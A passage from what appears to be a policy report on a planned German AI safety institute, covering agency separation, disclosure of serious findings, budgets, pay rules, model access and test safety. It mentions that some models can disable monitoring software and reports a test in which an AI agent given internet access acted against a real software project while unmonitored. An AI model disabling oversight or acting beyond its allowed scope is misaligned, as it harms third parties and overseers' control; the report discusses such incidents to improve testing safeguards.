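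There are several checks along the way. The BNetzA would have to show that it needed the Commission's help for its own work, which would be difficult if the model was not yet on the market in any product. The Commission could also decline. Providers of the most capable models must already report serious incidents to the AI Office, so it would get some of the same information without the institute. No case of this kind seems to have occurred. But a company's lawyers could advise silence even without a precedent, and Pralle and colleagues expect that the mere possibility of such a case could make providers hesitate.

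The law on market surveillance brings the two agencies closer together. In its March statement on the draft KI-MIG, the BSI welcomed the "close interlocking" of the BNetzA's market surveillance with its own technical expertise (BSI, 2026). This is sensible for supervising products, because the BNetzA needs people who understand attacks on AI systems, but it is awkward for the institute, which needs developers to believe that its evaluators work separately from the inspectors.

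Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings with the BSI and the BNetzA, without naming developers. For instance, it could tell them that several current models can disable monitoring software, without saying which ones or how. An independent institute could follow this rule, but it would be harder to follow inside the nucleus, where the officials who make the findings already work for these agencies. The BSI and the BNetzA would have to separate these officials from their enforcement departments and give them their own files and superiors. Even then, so few companies make frontier models that an expert could sometimes guess which developer a finding was about.

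### After a serious finding

The remedy protects access by removing the detail a regulator would need to act. Wählisch objects to this kind of outcome, writing that without a formal route from evaluation to action, the institute could produce "technically impressive research that leads to zero changes". He wants the government to specify which authority can demand a correction, when the BSI, the BNetzA or the AI Office must be involved, and when the public should hear about a danger.

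The British institute shows why he is worried. It cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that developers can withdraw their cooperation at any time. Wählisch points out that a company can mention the government's tests in its own reports without revealing the results or whether the testers thought its response adequate. The public then mistakes the test for a seal of approval. An institute that depends on the company's goodwill may be slow to correct that impression.

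On 3 November 2026, the association of Germany's TÜV technical inspection companies and the TÜV AI.Lab proposed independent testing of powerful AI during development, before release and in operation, according to *Frontier-KI* in *manage it*. The tests would cover a model's capabilities together with its safeguards and the conditions in which people use it, and would include models developed outside Europe. In factories, transport and energy supply, independent testing organisations would contribute their knowledge of the sector. The proposal is a political demand and would go beyond the existing structures. TÜV companies earn their living from inspections, so they have an interest in more of them.

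They are right, however, that a model can pass a laboratory test and still be dangerous in a particular chemical plant. AISI Deutschland could not inspect every such plant, and trying would be a poor use of scarce evaluators. Sector inspectors could do that work later, using the institute's methods. But their proposal does not solve the problem of access before release, because a foreign developer would still have to hand over its model, either voluntarily or because European law required it.

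An institute without powers can still get others to act, often without involving a regulator. If it finds a flaw before a model is released, the developer can fix it quietly. If a model is good at attacking a type of industrial control system, the BSI can warn the operators without naming the model. Ministries can decide not to buy a product. But if the developer disputes a serious finding or refuses to act on it, only an authority with power over the company can help.

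Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts, which has no enforcement powers, can already send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. Germany could write a comparable procedure into all of its institute's testing agreements. Ordinary findings would remain confidential. For a few defined dangers, the institute would first inform the developer, give it a set period to fix the problem, and then report the model by name to the AI Office. Security researchers handle software flaws in much the same way. They tell the manufacturer, wait, and publish the flaw if it isn't fixed.

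Some developers would refuse to sign, and the institute would lose access to their models. The loss might be small if the list of dangers was short, since the providers of the most capable models already have reporting duties under the AI Act. A known rule would also be easier for a company to accept than uncertainty about what the BNetzA might do. The rule would not help with a danger that threatened only Germany, or with a genome model outside the AI Office's jurisdiction. For those, the federal government would have to decide in advance which German authority takes over, and it does not seem to have done so publicly.

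## Can the institute get the staff, money and model access it needs?

Most German advocates of a national institute had the British one in mind, and Bitkom wants AISI Deutschland to copy it as closely as possible. Whether that is realistic depends on what staff, money and model access the British institute has and how it got them.

### What the British institute has

Britain's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and long-term commitments from the government. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing capacity. More than 100 of its staff are technical. Bitkom puts the total at over 250, including policy and operations teams with people from the prime minister's office and the national security community.

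The British institute is part of the science ministry, but many of its leaders come from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Bitkom reports that the British assembled a team of leading researchers within the first eleven weeks, and that the then prime minister personally helped recruit them.

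Bitkom converts the British budget to just over €76 million. For 250 people, that is about €300,000 per person. The average salary must be much lower, because the budget also has to cover offices, equipment and probably some of the £15 million or more that the institute can give to outside researchers. The budget probably does not pay for the supercomputers. A German institute without similar access to public machines would have to spend part of its money on computing.

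### What the German proposals would pay for

Most German proposals are for €60 million to €75 million a year, according to Pralle and colleagues. The higher figure is the minimum Bitkom wants after the first two years, for which it wants at least €100 million in total. At the British cost per head, the proposals would pay for roughly the following numbers of staff.

| Budget | Per year | Staff at British cost |
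|---|---|---|
| British institute | €76 million | 250 |
| Bitkom, from the third year | €75 million | about 250 |
| Lower German proposal | €60 million | about 200 |
| Bitkom, first two years | €50 million | about 165 |
| Approved for AISI Deutschland | no public figure | unknown |

Even the smallest of these sums would pay for a serious laboratory, though this is only an illustration, since German costs may differ and a new institute has to buy secure computers before it can test much.

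The government has not promised the institute staff, money or model access. The cabinet adopted its draft budget for 2027 in July 2026. A month later, Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026) noted that it was still unclear whether the draft contained money for the institute, and under which heading. The government still had no concrete financial plans when it answered the Bundestag in October, and no approved sum seems to have been published since. The draft does give the BSI considerably more money. The item for its specialist administrative spending, for example, rises by €58.4 million to €153.7 million. Some of the increase may support the nucleus, but Bitkom points out that the draft does not show in detail how the BSI will distribute it.

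Germany could afford the institute. The same draft sets aside €501 million for protecting the federal government's own IT systems, more than six times what Bitkom wants for AISI Deutschland.

Bitkom proposes releasing the money in stages, and only as the institute succeeds in hiring first-rate technical staff. This is a sensible way to avoid spending a large budget on an ordinary authority. It could also delay hiring, because a well-known scientist considering the top job will want to know how many people she can employ. The government could avoid this by guaranteeing the budget for the director and a founding team in advance and making only the later stages conditional.

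### The rule against better pay

Pralle and colleagues doubt that ordinary German public-sector pay can attract sought-after AI experts. They cite a 45 percent increase in pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment since 2023. That figure comes from a report by the payroll company Rise, not from official statistics, but the institute would certainly be competing with employers who can pay far more than a ministry.

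Moving the work out of the civil service does not by itself solve the pay problem. Under a budget rule called the *Besserstellungsverbot* (prohibition on preferential treatment), organisations funded mainly by the federal government may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. The rule stops ministries from getting round the federal pay scales by setting up outside bodies.

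The Max Planck Society and other German research organisations on a statutory list already have an exception that lets them pay their scientists more, provided that the extra money comes from non-public sources. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetzes* (2026), a bill sent to parliament in March, would extend this exception to non-profit research institutions that receive federal money only for particular projects. The bill would probably not help AISI Deutschland, which will need permanent federal funding, and the law does not cover the federal ministries' own research bodies. Paying evaluators with private money would also make it hard for the institute to claim independence, because private funding for AI research comes largely from the AI industry.

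### A company on the SPRIND model

Kira and Bitkom both propose a federally owned limited company (GmbH) with its own exemption from the pay rule. Kira names the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation (SPRIND) as the model. SPRIND looks for risky inventions that could transform a market and helps finance them. Like an AI safety institute, it needs people whom private employers also want.

Section 5 of the *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2023), the law that governs SPRIND, allows the agency to pay its employees and managers more than comparable federal employees if there are compelling reasons. SPRIND decides this itself, so it can make a candidate a binding offer without waiting for a ministry.

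Section 3(2) lets SPRIND carry up to 30 percent of its funds for promoting innovations into later years. Rafael Laguna, SPRIND's founding director, told the Bundestag that this gave the agency urgently needed flexibility. Under the same rule, an institute with €60 million a year could carry over up to €18 million. If a developer postponed a release from November to February, the institute could keep the money for testing that model instead of having to spend it by December. The wording would need some adjustment, however, because SPRIND spends much of its money on other people's projects, while an AI safety institute would spend most of it on its own staff and computers.

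SPRIND's history also shows why the company form alone is not enough. The government founded SPRIND as a GmbH in December 2019, but the agency waited four years for looser legal and financial rules. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Arbeitsweise der Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (2023) proposed them in August 2023, and the law took effect at the end of that year. Bitkom therefore wants a cabinet decision to found the institute as a company quickly, and a law to add the pay exemption and, later, access to classified material.

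The institute may not need to be a company. The British institute is part of a ministry and still pays more than the rest of the civil service. Pralle and colleagues favour a GmbH but leave open whether a body under public law could have similar freedoms. The exemption from the pay rule matters more than the legal form, and the government needs parliament's approval for it in either case.

The SPRIND Act gives the supervising ministry an unrestricted right to information, which would be risky to copy. That right is reasonable for an agency that hands out public money, but an AI safety institute would hold developers' secrets, and the developers would worry about who else in government could read them. A law for AISI Deutschland would have to let the ministry check the institute's accounts and the quality of its work without receiving every test result.

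### Why a developer would agree to a test

Germany can fund and staff an institute by itself. Access to unreleased models is harder to get, because developers grant it voluntarily and most of the leading ones are American.

Bitkom argues that developers show the British institute unreleased models because they benefit from its skill. The institute has published at the leading AI conferences and in the journal *Science*. Bitkom's explanation is plausible, since evaluators who have tested several companies' models may notice things that a developer's own staff miss.

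To get access to models, AISI Deutschland would have to offer developers something they do not already get from the British institute. Each additional tester takes up developers' time shortly before a release and adds another place secrets could leak from. Developers would have little reason to accept this from a German team that only repeated the British tests. They would be more likely to give access to a team that could test a model against the control systems of German factories, using the BSI's knowledge of how attackers get into such systems.

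It is also hard to build a reputation without access, but the institute could start with models that developers have published for download. The British institute has open-sourced many of its evaluation tools, including Inspect, so a German team would not have to build everything from scratch. Good work on published models could persuade developers to show the institute unreleased ones later. Until then, Germany would learn about many of the most capable models only after their release. The advocates promised more than this, but it would still be an improvement on Germany's position when Anthropic presented Mythos.

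### The American government's consent

Even if a developer agreed to let AISI Deutschland test its models, the US government could prevent the test. In June 2026, it blocked Anthropic's newest models using export controls, its rules on which technology may leave the country. Running the test on the developer's servers in the United States might not solve the problem, because a restriction could cover use by foreigners as well as the transfer of the model.

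The US government has its own reasons to be careful with these models. The Decoder mentions reports that Anthropic sends engineers to help the government deploy them, including for offensive operations. A government that uses a model to attack computer networks may not want even an ally to measure exactly what the model can do.

Pralle and colleagues cite recent reporting on the British institute as a sign that access to models before release may be difficult to get in any event. They do not describe the difficulties, and for Germany the cause would matter a great deal. If the companies have become more reluctant, a useful offer from Berlin might still persuade them. If the American government is the obstacle, only an agreement between governments would help. The Chancellery would have to negotiate it from a weaker position than the United Kingdom, which has a tested institute and belongs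 to the Five Eyes.

The natural partner for such an agreement would be the American institute, but the Trump administration changed its name and mission in 2025, giving national security more weight. Wählisch writes in Tech Policy Press that such a change can affect an institute's research priorities and its relationships with companies. A partnership on cyberattacks would probably survive a change of government in Washington, but one on loss of control might not, so Germany should not make its own work on loss of control depend on American cooperation.

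Germany could also protect its own institute from a sudden change of this kind. Since the pay exemption requires a law anyway, the same law could define the institute's mission and guarantee its right to publish unwelcome findings. A later majority in the Bundestag could still change the law, but it would have to do so openly.

### OpenAI's support

At least one American developer, OpenAI, says it wants a German institute. Its Irish subsidiary made an entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register on 5 August 2026, after the decision to found AISI Deutschland but before the institute's official opening. According to *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), the company advocates an AI safety institute in Germany and contributes its experience from abroad.

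OpenAI's lobbying for an institute is mildly encouraging for access, because the company will find it awkward to then refuse to work with it. OpenAI also knows from its dealings with other institutes how testing works in practice, and German officials should ask it about this.

But the institute would be testing OpenAI's models. The company would benefit from tests that cost it little and that its models are likely to pass, and it may prefer a friendly institute without powers to stricter regulation. The entry does not specify what kind of institute OpenAI wants, so there is no evidence that it has asked for anything improper. Bitkom has a similar conflict of interest. Its members include nearly all the large global technology companies, and its proposal for an institute without regulatory powers suits them. There are good independent arguments for that proposal, but the government should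 not treat the industry's agreement as further evidence for it.

The government can take OpenAI's advice on how to run secure tests while keeping the company out of decisions about which dangers to test for and what counts as a serious result. It should also publish what developers propose. It could ask OpenAI for a written commitment to let the institute test its next major model before release, which would be more useful than an entry in a lobbying register.

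Hiring also creates conflicts of interest, because many of the best candidates will have worked for a developer, as several of the British institute's leaders did, and some will hope to go back. An institute that refused to employ them would lose much of the available expertise. It could instead bar new staff from working on their former employer's models for a time, but a small team would then sometimes have to do without the person who knows a model best.

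### Keeping the tests under control

Evaluators often weaken a model's safeguards and give it software tools to see its full capabilities. This makes the test more informative but also more dangerous. During the British institute's tests in July 2026, an AI agent acted against a real software project. Staff had deliberately given the agent internet access and were not actively monitoring it. The institute's team discovered the behaviour, disclosed it and set out to change its testing practices.

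This should worry a new institute, because it happened at probably the most experienced one of its kind. Wählisch recommends strict controls on access to outside systems, continuous monitoring, clear limits on what agents may do, and an independent review of serious incidents. For most tests, a closed copy of a network would be enough. If a test needs the internet, someone should be watching and able to stop it at once.

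These precautions also affect the institute's chances of getting access, since a developer will want to know how the institute secures its tests before handing over an unreleased model. They cost money as well. A test of an agent can run for many hours, and if people have to watch it throughout, a team of 200 will complete fewer tests than if the tests could run unattended.
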